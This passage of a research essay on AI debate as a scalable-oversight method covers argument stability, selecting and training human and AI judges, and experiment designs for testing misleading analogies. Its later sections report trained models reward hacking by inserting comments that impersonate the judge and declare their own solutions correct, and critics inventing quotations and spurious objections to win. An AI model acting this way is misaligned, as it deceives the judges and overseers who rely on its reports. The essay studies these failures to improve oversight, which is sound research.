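Their condition for a truthful prover to win is called stability. In July 2026 they corrected an error in how they had defined it. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε:

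P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few of them can be wrong without changing what the majority found. In that example, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

A single analogy does badly by this standard because its conclusion depends on every line of the form. If each of five lines has a 2% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion loses its support 10% of the time. So ρ is 5, the worst possible value for five subclaims.

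A debater who uses several separate analogies can lower ρ by claiming only that most of them support the answer. Suppose six out of nine do. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is 3. If all nine had to hold, ρ would be 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 27 when ρ is 3 and 729 when ρ is 9.

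The sources may share a mistake, however. Suppose each of nine sources supports the answer and has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, most of them will be wrong about once in 30,000 times. If they all depend on the same assumption, they will all be wrong 5% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note about the earlier version of the protocol, explains why checking sources one at a time won't reveal this. If the correlation between any two errors is c, then n sources are worth about

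n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine sources are worth 1.8. The life jacket, the armbands and the rubber ring share a mistake in this way.

Even a stable argument can fail if the human judge is wrong about the last subclaim. If most people believe that a swimmer who takes off a life jacket makes the pool rise, the estimator scores higher by predicting that belief than by giving the physically correct answer. Prover-estimator debate is designed to handle hidden flaws, not mistakes that judges naturally make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that future protocols should address.

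The first attempt to train models with the complete protocol failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimates were all close to 50%.

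Guan and Hou say the result doesn't refute the theory, but they blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their experiment can't establish that, because models this small may be unable to break down an argument. They also trained the estimator directly on whether each subclaim was true, whereas in the original protocol a person judges only the last one. One remedy they propose is making the prover use fixed types of subclaim with required fields, and a written form for analogies would do much the same.

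### A sample set of rules

The following rules are for factual questions, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. **Cases first.** Before anyone assigns the answers, a copy of the model lists several comparable cases and what happened in each. Both debaters can dispute the entries. The copy has no side to defend, so it has less reason to leave out inconvenient cases.
2. **Simultaneous openings.** Both debaters write their first arguments without seeing the other's, and explain directly why their answer is right before using any analogy. A judge who hears the mechanism first has something to compare the analogy with.
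3. **A form for every analogy used as evidence.** The debater states the source, the mapping, what happens in the source and why. The form has its own character allowance, so that filling it in doesn't use up the space for other arguments. A debater who calls an analogy an explanation can't rely on it as evidence later.
4. **Challenges to any line.** The opponent can challenge a line or point out a missing one, and can cross-examine a copy of the debater from just after it filled in the form. The judge sees how many copies gave each answer, so one careless reply can't pass for a contradiction.
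5. **One line at a time.** The opponent chooses one challenged line for the next round. If it fails, the judge disregards the analogy and the debater loses a small part of the reward, but the debate continues. In Barnes and colleagues' rules the whole debate would be lost, which is too harsh on a truthful debater whose main argument never needed the analogy.
6. **No new sources in the last round.** Every analogy then gets at least one reply.
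7. **Two reading orders.** Different judges read the same debate with different sides first. If reading order changes the verdict, the designer should treat the result as uncertain.

The penalty in rule 5 is hard to set. If it is too small, misleading debaters will keep trying analogies until one survives. If it is too large, truthful debaters will avoid analogies even when the judge needs one.

These rules would make debates longer and more expensive. A designer who could adopt only some of them should keep the form's line about what happens in the source. In the life jacket example, that line is 39 characters long, and the misleading debater had left it out.

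## Choosing and training the judges

A debater who fills in the form has to write that the pool's water level rises, but the judge still has to realise that it doesn't. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier of whatever abilities the judge brings to it. A strong judge can follow arguments they would never have thought of and will give up a mistaken belief once a debater exposes it, so training rewards debaters for exposing mistakes. A judge who favours arguments that confirm what they already think rewards debaters for supplying them, and may end up further from the truth than without a debate.

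Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. If the best honest case beats the best misleading case 55% of the time, debaters who can choose their own answers will learn to defend true ones. With a slightly worse judge, the figure might be 45%, and they would learn to defend false ones. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and warn that it may vary between questions. Someone who has studied physics may be able to judge the ice cube question well enough but not a dispute about a contract.

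In 2019 AI systems couldn't yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with human debaters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. A limit of a few hundred characters per turn should therefore remove some of the advantage, and in a debate the opponent is an AI system too. Even so, a judge who is good enough for human debaters may not be for AI systems.

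### What forecasting tournaments suggest

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges." Their model was the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its volunteers estimated the probability of world events, and each year the most accurate 2% joined teams of "superforecasters."

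Training made forecasters slightly but consistently more accurate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared trained forecasters with a control group over four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. For a debate judge who is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, that score is

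0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and lower is better. Cutting it by 6% to 11% would be like going from 70% accuracy to between 73% and 75%, with confidence to match.

*Better forecasting* notes that there is limited evidence that people can learn to overcome their biases, and calls the forecasters' training a rare exception. It also notes that they had up to an hour of training each year, so the four-year result doesn't show that the benefit of one session lasts four years. Irving and Askell report that brief training in probability still helped after one to two years.

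Some lessons from forecasting training would suit debate judges. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the training encouraged forecasters to use reference classes and to average several estimates. Those habits would discourage a judge from relying on a single comparable case. But Chang and colleagues left it to future work to find out which parts of the training helped.

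Mellers and colleagues also found that training, teamwork and grouping the best performers improved both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They have good resolution if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Debate judges need resolution above all, because a judge who always says 50% can be perfectly calibrated without helping to decide which debater is right.

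Choosing good judges may achieve more than training ordinary ones, if skill lasts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) followed 743 forecasters over two years and found that their skill was consistent. The best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about geopolitics. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters' performance did not regress to the mean in either of two consecutive years.

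People chosen for high scores tend to do worse next time because some of them were lucky. This is called regression to the mean. For example, a designer might have 1,000 debate judges, of whom 100 are right 80% of the time and 900 are right 65% of the time. If the designer tests each judge on 20 debates and keeps everyone who gets at least 17 right, about 41 of the better judges will pass, but so will about 40 of the others. All the judges who pass will have scored at least 85% on the test, but on later debates they will average only about 73%. The designer needs longer tests or several rounds of selection.

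Forecasters eventually find out what happened, and nobody in the tournaments was rewarded for misleading them. Debate judges can find out whether they were right only on questions with known answers, and their skill then has to carry over to questions whose answers aren't known. Knowledge of geopolitics also helped forecasters, but debate is meant for subjects the judge doesn't know.

### Teaching people to judge arguments

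Researchers have studied how to teach reasoning in classrooms, courts and campaigns against misinformation, but none of the work below trained judges for AI debates.

In 2013 Yi Song and Ralph Ferretti taught college students to revise their essays by asking and answering critical questions. Those students wrote better essays than the comparison groups, with more counterarguments and rebuttals. A judge needs a similar habit of looking for objections. But the study measured writing, so it doesn't show that the students got better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

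In 2018 John Cook, who studies misinformation about climate change, and two colleagues analysed 42 common claims that deny human-caused climate change and recommended using parallel arguments to explain the errors. One such claim is that people can't be changing the climate now because it changed naturally in the past. A parallel would be that people can't start forest fires because lightning started them long before people existed. A judge can learn what is wrong with a false analogy in the same way, without any logical terminology. The analysis didn't measure how much people learn from this method.

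Cook had already tested a related approach with Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker in 2017. Some participants first read how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, then saw a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected climate science. The warning neutralised the petition's misleading effect. But the warning was about fake experts, not false analogies, and participants answered questions soon after reading it. The experiment also didn't test whether the warning made them more suspicious of genuine experts.

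Even court judges, who have long experience of weighing arguments, can accept an answer because it feels right. In 2007 Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported that 252 Florida trial judges solved an average of 1.23 of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The life jacket analogy can mislead judges through the same weakness. Among other remedies, the researchers proposed checklists to make judges slow down and consider every relevant factor, but they didn't test whether checklists made decisions more accurate.

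Legal experience seems to protect judges from political bias when they interpret the law. Kahan and colleagues gave statutory interpretation problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. The students were only modestly less biased than the public, which suggests that a few years of study are not enough. However, people who become judges may have been different before they trained. The same judges were as divided as other people about climate change and legalising marijuana, so the protection didn't extend beyond the law. A debate judge who learns to assess analogies about physics may therefore be no better at assessing analogies about economics.

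For some mistakes, letting judges ask questions is a simpler remedy than training. In one of Irving and Askell's informal debates about theoretical computer science, a layperson chose the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. The truthful debater never found out about the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

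### Better judgment or just more scepticism

Lessons about bad arguments can make people suspicious of all arguments. A judge who rejects every analogy will never be misled by the life jacket analogy, but will also reject the sound comparison with a plain ice cube.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of good analogies that a judge accepts, and F the share of bad ones. The judge's ability to tell them apart, called d-prime, is

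d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A judge who accepts good and bad analogies equally often has a d′ of 0. The judge's reluctance to accept any analogy, called the criterion, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The table compares invented results from two training courses.

| | Good analogies accepted | Bad analogies accepted | d′ | c |
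|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After a course that teaches suspicion | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After a course that teaches discernment | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Both courses reduce acceptance of bad analogies from 60% to 40%, so they would look equally successful in a study that tested only bad analogies. But the course in suspicion also makes judges reject more good analogies, and d′ falls from 0.59 to 0.51. If half of all analogies are good, these judges are right 60% of the time both before and after the course. In a real study, a drop in d′ this small could easily be due to chance. With 100 good and 100 bad analogies both before and after the course, the standard error of the change would be about 0.26. The result would not be evidence that the judges had become better at telling good analogies from bad.

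Suspicion can still be useful if most of the analogies judges see are bad. If three quarters are bad, the first course raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. But it also deprives truthful debaters of their sound analogies, and misleading debaters can switch to another tactic.

In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of two games that teach people to recognise fake news. When the true and false news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. Similarly, judges in the detective-story experiment who noticed manipulation followed it less often without becoming more accurate.

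A course for debate judges should therefore include sound analogies as well as false ones, ideally about the same subject. Judges could compare the life jacket argument with Epstein's argument about popping the bubble, and receive feedback on both. Their scores should count rejecting a sound analogy as an error.

### Evaluators who trust the AI too much

Human judges may also be too trusting if they know which answer an AI system favours. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

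In the larger of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. On average, research made people more confident in its answer even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Someone researching the life jacket analogy could make the same mistake. They would easily confirm that a swimmer floats lower without a jacket, but that isn't the claim that needs checking.

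Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten other people, who did their research without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so the experiment doesn't show that a good checklist would fail. But a long list can take time away from the most important question, which for an analogy may be what happens in its source.

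Arguments for both answers may reduce this excessive trust. In the other experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to an AI model that had been right on three of them when asked directly. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. The odds they gave that the model's original answer was right then rose roughly threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone would have scored 75%. However, the analysis found no reliable difference in how much the two groups had improved.

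The experiment also gives some reason not to choose judges by reasoning tests alone. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with numeracy and no significant correlation with a test of resisting intuitive wrong answers. Four questions measure a person's accuracy poorly, so the true correlations may be higher, but a record of correct verdicts is still the more direct test.

A designer can easily hide which answer the model gives when asked directly, but judges may guess it. If the question is whether an AI system is safe, they will probably expect the system to say yes. Giving judges more time to reflect isn't a proven remedy either. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists both this and giving more weight to confident judges among the open questions about human supervision. It cites research suggesting that people should decide both very easy and very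 hard questions quickly.

### AI judges

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can give, so AI models will probably have to judge many of the debates. They cost less than human judges and can read the same debate many times, but a good explanation can also mislead them.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI models whether proposed answers to questions about images were correct. Without an explanation, the models accepted about 58% of wrong answers and 77% of right ones, rates close to those of the untrained judges in the table above. With a plausible explanation, they accepted about 70% of wrong answers and 87% of right ones. The criterion shifted towards acceptance, with no clear change in average d′. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have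 missed the problem.

Ordinary explanations misled the models as much as deliberately persuasive ones did, and more rhetoric didn't increase the effect. A filter for emotional or manipulative language would therefore miss many misleading explanations, as well as the life jacket analogy. Even on easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Instructions to judge conservatively helped some models a great deal and others not at all. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. No opponent attacked the explanations, so the experiment is closer to a consultancy than to a debate.

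An opponent helps only some AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming and logic problems. Another copy of the strong model acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models, and averaged each judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. Debate raised the average by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

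In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In a review of correct verdicts after full debates, these judges had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of cases. The other two pairs' judges had done so in only 31% and 53%, because they often just summarised the critic's opinion. In the life jacket debate, checking would mean adding up the water displaced by the body and the jacket, rather than just reporting that the debaters disagree about the pool.

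Later rebuttals made almost no difference. Elasky and colleagues suggest that designers could save money on this kind of task by using a single critique. That would be risky for analogies in debates with simultaneous openings, because the critic in their experiment saw the whole solution before writing anything. The two conditions for success are based on only five pairs, so they are a hypothesis that needs further testing, but they are still useful to check before choosing an AI judge.

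An advocate's skill can also sway AI judges. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 AI judges on 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one court judge had dissented in each case, so there was no agreed right answer. Four AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides. The experiment assigned them to sides at random, so each would have won half the time if skill made no difference. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of cases.

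A judge should be open to better arguments, so these figures don't show that the AI judges were wrong to change their verdicts. Resistance to persuasion can also be a misleading sign of a good judge. The smallest version of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, appeared to be the least persuadable judge when it read both sides. But reversing the order of the sides changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it read only an argument for the answer it had initially rejected, it switched 82% of the time. It resisted skilled advocates because it couldn't tell which of two arguments was better, and its verdicts were partly random.

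Human experts don't provide a clear standard for comparison. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, hardly better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated them lowest. AI judges evidently respond to some qualities that these graduates didn't consider important, so a debater trained to persuade an AI judge may learn tricks that wouldn't work on a person.

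AI models may be better than people at applying explicit rules. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model followed precedent more accurately than human judges who had decided the same cases in earlier experiments. But its strict approach closely matched that of students, who aren't qualified to be judges, so it is unclear whether its accuracy made it a better judge. In a debate about the ice cube, a model like this could check that the debater has filled in every line of the form, but it would still need to work out whether the pool rises.

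## How to test the safeguards, including against trained debaters

The swimmer analogy may mislead a judge about the pool, but floating objects confuse people however a debater describes them. To separate these two causes of error, researchers need to have some judges read the argument with the analogy and others read it without. None of the debate experiments so far has done this. The design proposed below is based partly on the one Liu and colleagues used for their detective stories.

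### One argument in two wordings

Each side of the debate has one passage that the experimenter can change. It contains either an analogy or a literal explanation of the same length. A literal version of the life jacket argument might read:

> The bubble holds up the ice by making it lighter for its size. When a floating thing loses its support, it sinks deeper and pushes more water aside. Melting lets the bubble out, so the water rises.

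Like the analogy, this is 197 characters long and leaves out the water that the support used to displace. Equal length matters because longer arguments may persuade people simply by being longer. Both debaters work from the same list of facts, and the rest of the debate stays the same. Every question then comes in four versions:

| | Misleading side explains literally | Misleading side uses an analogy |
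|---|---|---|
| Truthful side explains literally | Neither | Misleading only |
| Truthful side uses an analogy | Truthful only | Both |

Each judge reads one randomly chosen version of one question. For each version, half the judges read the truthful side first, because speaking order may affect verdicts as much as wording does.

The literal and analogical versions of an argument can't match perfectly, because the literal version states a general rule that an opponent can attack, while the analogy leaves the rule unstated. This difference is part of what makes an analogy hard to answer, so the experiment should keep it. The experiment will then measure the full effect of replacing a literal argument with an analogy, not the effect of vividness alone. The truthful side's analogies also have to be as clear and familiar as the misleading side's. People who don't judge the debates could check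 this beforehand.

To measure how much a direct reply helps the judge, the experimenter can run every version twice, once with a general reply and once with one that addresses the passage directly. The same comparison works for the other safeguards, such as the written form or cross-examination.

### What to measure

Let a be the number of percentage points that an analogy adds to the truthful side's win rate, and b the number that it adds to the misleading side's. If the two effects simply add up, the truthful side's win rates in the four versions are related like this:

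truthful only − misleading only = a + b

both − neither = a − b

The average shift towards the side with the analogy is half of a + b, but the effect on accuracy when both sides use analogies is a − b. If a and b are both 8.6 points, analogies are persuasive but leave accuracy unchanged when both sides use them. If a is 2 and b is 15.2, the average shift is again 8.6, but accuracy drops by 13.2 points when both sides use them. Running only the two one-sided versions couldn't distinguish these cases, so the experiment needs all four versions.

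Judges should also give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer is right. Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which is harder to compare with accuracy. An analogy that changes no verdicts can still do harm if it makes judges more confident in wrong answers, because a designer may act only on confident verdicts.

The last measure is false recall. The experimenter tests it after the verdict, because testing earlier would alert judges to the missing step. The experimenter takes the transcript away and shows the judge a list of statements. Some come from the debate, and others are plausible but unrelated to the analogy. One is an inference that the analogy invites but nobody stated, such as that the pool rises. The judge marks the statements they think a debater wrote. If judges who read the analogy mark the unstated inference more often than those who read the literal version,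 the false memories that Blanchette and Dunbar found also occur in debates.

### Choosing the questions

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for questions in debate experiments. The ice cube question meets most of them:

| Criterion | The ice cube question |
|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes |
| A false answer is plausible | Yes |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes, if the judge hasn't studied physics |
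| A complete proof is too long for the debate | No, the calculation takes 154 characters |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes, the arithmetic |
| Nothing gives the liar away | Yes, if an AI model writes both sides |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Not with one puzzle |
| The question tests a known bias (optional) | Yes, trust in familiar comparisons |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Only partly |

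The ice cube question fails the fourth criterion, so it doesn't belong in the main experiment. If one debater can write out the whole proof, the experiment tests whether the judge can follow a calculation, not whether an exchange between debaters helps. The question would still make a good practice round. Harder problems in physics, statistics or software would suit the main experiment better, if experts agree on the answers.

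In Irving and Askell's prototype, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel from each. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which could expose the liar because people find it hard to lie quickly and fluently. An AI debater might not have this difficulty, so a result that depended on this trick would be weak evidence about AI debate. Showing judges a finished transcript removes most clues of this kind.

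### How many judges

The number of judges needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the truthful side's win rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When choices are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25.

Suppose an analogy shifts verdicts by 8.6 points, the average that Liu and colleagues found for their four techniques.

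| Comparison | Difference in win rates | Judges per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy on one side or on the other | 17.2 points | About 130 | About 260 |
| Analogy on one side or on neither | 8.6 points | About 530 | About 1,060 |

Moving the analogy from one side to the other doubles the difference, so the test needs only a quarter as many judges. By this standard, Liu and colleagues had enough judges to detect the combined effect of their techniques. For a single technique, they had fewer than 40 judges per side, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points.

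The same 1,060 judges are enough to estimate both a and b if the experimenter divides them equally among all four versions. Half of them then read a truthful side with an analogy and half read one without, and comparing these halves gives an estimate of a. Dividing the same judges differently gives an estimate of b. Comparing the version with both analogies to the version with neither uses only 265 judges per group, so it would reliably detect only a change in accuracy of about 12 points or more.

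Testing a safeguard takes more participants, because the experimenter has to measure the shift both with and without it. If a written form eliminated an 8.6-point shift, four groups of 265 people would be enough to detect the effect. If the form only halved the shift, each group would need about 1,060 people, or more than 4,200 in all.

Easier questions don't necessarily need fewer judges. When judges are right 84% of the time without the analogy, the same effect on the odds produces a gap of only about 9.4 points between the two one-sided versions, and each group needs about 240 judges.

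Recruiting this many judges is affordable. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and excluded 31 of 400 for failing a question about the story or reading too fast. At those rates, 1,060 usable judges would cost roughly $5,500 before the recruitment platform's fees.

### Few questions and repeated debates

The calculation assumes that an analogy works equally well on every question. In practice, one question may suit a vivid comparison and another may not. Suppose the shift averages 8.6 points but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The comparison between the two one-sided versions then needs more judges, depending on the number of questions:

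| Questions | Judges per group |
|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 12 | About 1,150 |
| 20 | About 280 |
| 40 | About 180 |
| 100 | About 150 |

An experiment on analogies should use at least 40 questions, even if only nine people judge each one. With four questions, the variation between them alone produces a standard error of 5 points, and the experiment needs one of about 3. Adding judges would measure the same four questions more precisely but would not reduce this error. Liu and colleagues used four stories, and their interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points reflects uncertainty about the judges, not about how the results would differ with other stories.

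Reusing the same transcript creates a similar problem, because everyone who reads it sees the same lucky or clumsy phrase. If m people judge each transcript and their verdicts have a correlation of r beyond what the experimental condition explains, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

If the correlation between judgments of the same transcript (r) is 0.05, the number of judgments needed rises from 130 to about 156 with five judges per transcript, and to about 250 with 20. Writing several versions of each analogy is therefore better than showing one version to many people.

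### Preselected analogies

An experimenter who tries many analogies and reports the best will overstate how well analogies work. Suppose 20 analogies have no effect and 40 people judge each one. The best of the 20 will win about 65% of its debates on average, by luck. Choosing analogies with one group of judges and measuring their effect with another avoids this problem.

Liu and colleagues took a similar precaution by screening their debates with AI models and measuring the effect on people. Screened analogies may still do better than ordinary ones, so the experimenter should measure both kinds and report how many candidates the screening removed.

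### Why prompted debaters are too weak a test

An AI model that is only prompted to write a misleading analogy is an unpractised debater, because it writes what people in general might find convincing and never learns which attempts succeeded. Elasky and colleagues, for example, tested only prompted models and did not study the effects of training. Tests need to show whether the winning strategy is honest, but Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters could suggest that honesty wins when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

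Drafting many arguments and submitting the one the judge likes best is an easy step towards training a debater. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model trained through self-play against AI judges without reference answers became more convincing but not more correct. The same pattern appeared without training when Zhou selected the drafts the judge liked best in programming and competition mathematics. The gap between apparent and real success can be at most 1 minus the accuracy, so the hardest questions leave the most room for deception. But selection finds only arguments the model might already have written, while training can gradually lead it to ones it would almost never have tried.

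Training can also override a debater's instructions. In most runs, Brown-Cohen and Kenton told their critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because training rewarded critics when their opponents lost. A critic with openly adversarial instructions learned the same behaviour. In another test, the model that proposed solutions was told to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. A debater's behaviour before training is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, whether it was told to be honest or to give wrong answers.

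### What debaters learn when they train to win

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear sign that training debaters can help the judge. Small language models argued about stories that the judge, a larger model trained on human verdicts, couldn't read. Over 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same models before they trained to win. There was no such gain from training consultants, which try to persuade the judge without an opponent.

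After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over to another AI judge. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have learned quirks of the judge they trained on.

Those results are less encouraging for anyone who relies on an opponent to expose a false analogy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time when they read arguments for both answers from consultants who never saw each other's work. They were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Judges evidently benefited from seeing evidence for both answers, but hardly at all from the refutations. Evidence alone can be enough when a quote from a story settles the question,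 but a judge needs a refutation to see what is wrong with the life jacket analogy.

In two experiments from 2026, a model chose its own answers to mathematics problems and a critic then attacked them. In the one by Wells and colleagues, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, the critic learned to approve a solution and then denounce it. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. The model could solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

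Brown-Cohen and Kenton used harder problems and compared training with a critic to training without one. Without a critic, the model learned reward hacking, gaining reward without doing the task well. It wrote comments that posed as the judge or the critic and declared its own solution correct. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell after an early peak.

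With a critic, this behaviour didn't develop and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic improved the peak, but acknowledge this is too confident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadier accuracy is the more useful result, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

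The critic pointed out steps that the solution had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguities in the problem. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and claimed that its opponent had misread the question. Although instructed to ignore persuasive language, the judge often believed the critic. Adding a rebuttal improved the weak judge's verdicts, even though the side that replied also used capital letters and accusations.

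Training a critic to recognize the truth was also much easier than training it to convince the judge. In a separate test, Brown-Cohen and Kenton rewarded a critic for judging solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A truthful debater who knows what is wrong with the life jacket analogy could likewise struggle to convince the judge.

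### What word limits cost

Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to limit the critic's visible text, because without a limit it soon won almost every debate. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the critic went over, and found similar peak accuracy with all three. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge might miss real mistakes as a result. Fifty words is enough to correct the claim about the pool and give the figures for the swimmer and the jacket, but probably not enough to answer the iceberg argument, which Barnes and Christiano broke into more than 20 claims.

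Short length limits may also encourage analogies, because a comparison can suggest a whole line of reasoning in one sentence. A test should include several limits and record how often debaters use analogies under each. If false analogies become more common and more successful as the limit shrinks, then using short limits to protect against long-winded critics has a drawback that an experiment on mathematics wouldn't reveal.

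In one test, Brown-Cohen and Kenton required the model to present its solutions in short numbered steps, which should have made them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than without the requirement, and reward hacking eventually became worse. The test had no critic to challenge a step, so it doesn't show that a required form for analogies would fail in a debate, but it is a good reason to test the form with debaters trained under it.

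### Whether trained debaters use analogies

Neither 2026 experiment reports analogies among the tactics the models learned, although one of Brown-Cohen and Kenton's sample solutions compares a pile of letters on a secretary's desk to a stack of plates. The comparison is sound, because the last letter in is the first out, but the solution wrongly assumes that the ninth letter is always the first one typed after lunch.

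This is weak evidence that analogies don't help debaters win. A debater can point to an equation when debating a mathematics problem, or to a quote when debating a hidden story. Analogies should be more useful when neither side has such definite evidence. The models may also have tried analogies too rarely for training to reinforce them.

A better test would start training with debaters that already use analogies often, with sound ones on the truthful side and false ones on the misleading side. If false analogies don't help, training should make them rarer, just as it removed the instruction to give wrong answers. If they become more common, the experimenter can replace each analogy in the final debates with a literal explanation of equal length and see whether the verdicts change. Both people and the AI model that supplied the reward should judge these debates, because a tactic that works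 on one may not work on the other.

The experimenter needs to know the correct answers to the test questions, even if the debaters never see them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that learning to persuade a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. High rewards on new questions therefore don't show that the debaters have become more truthful. Each training run counts as only one trial of the training method, however many debates it produces, so the experimenter needs several runs.

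### What should count as a pass

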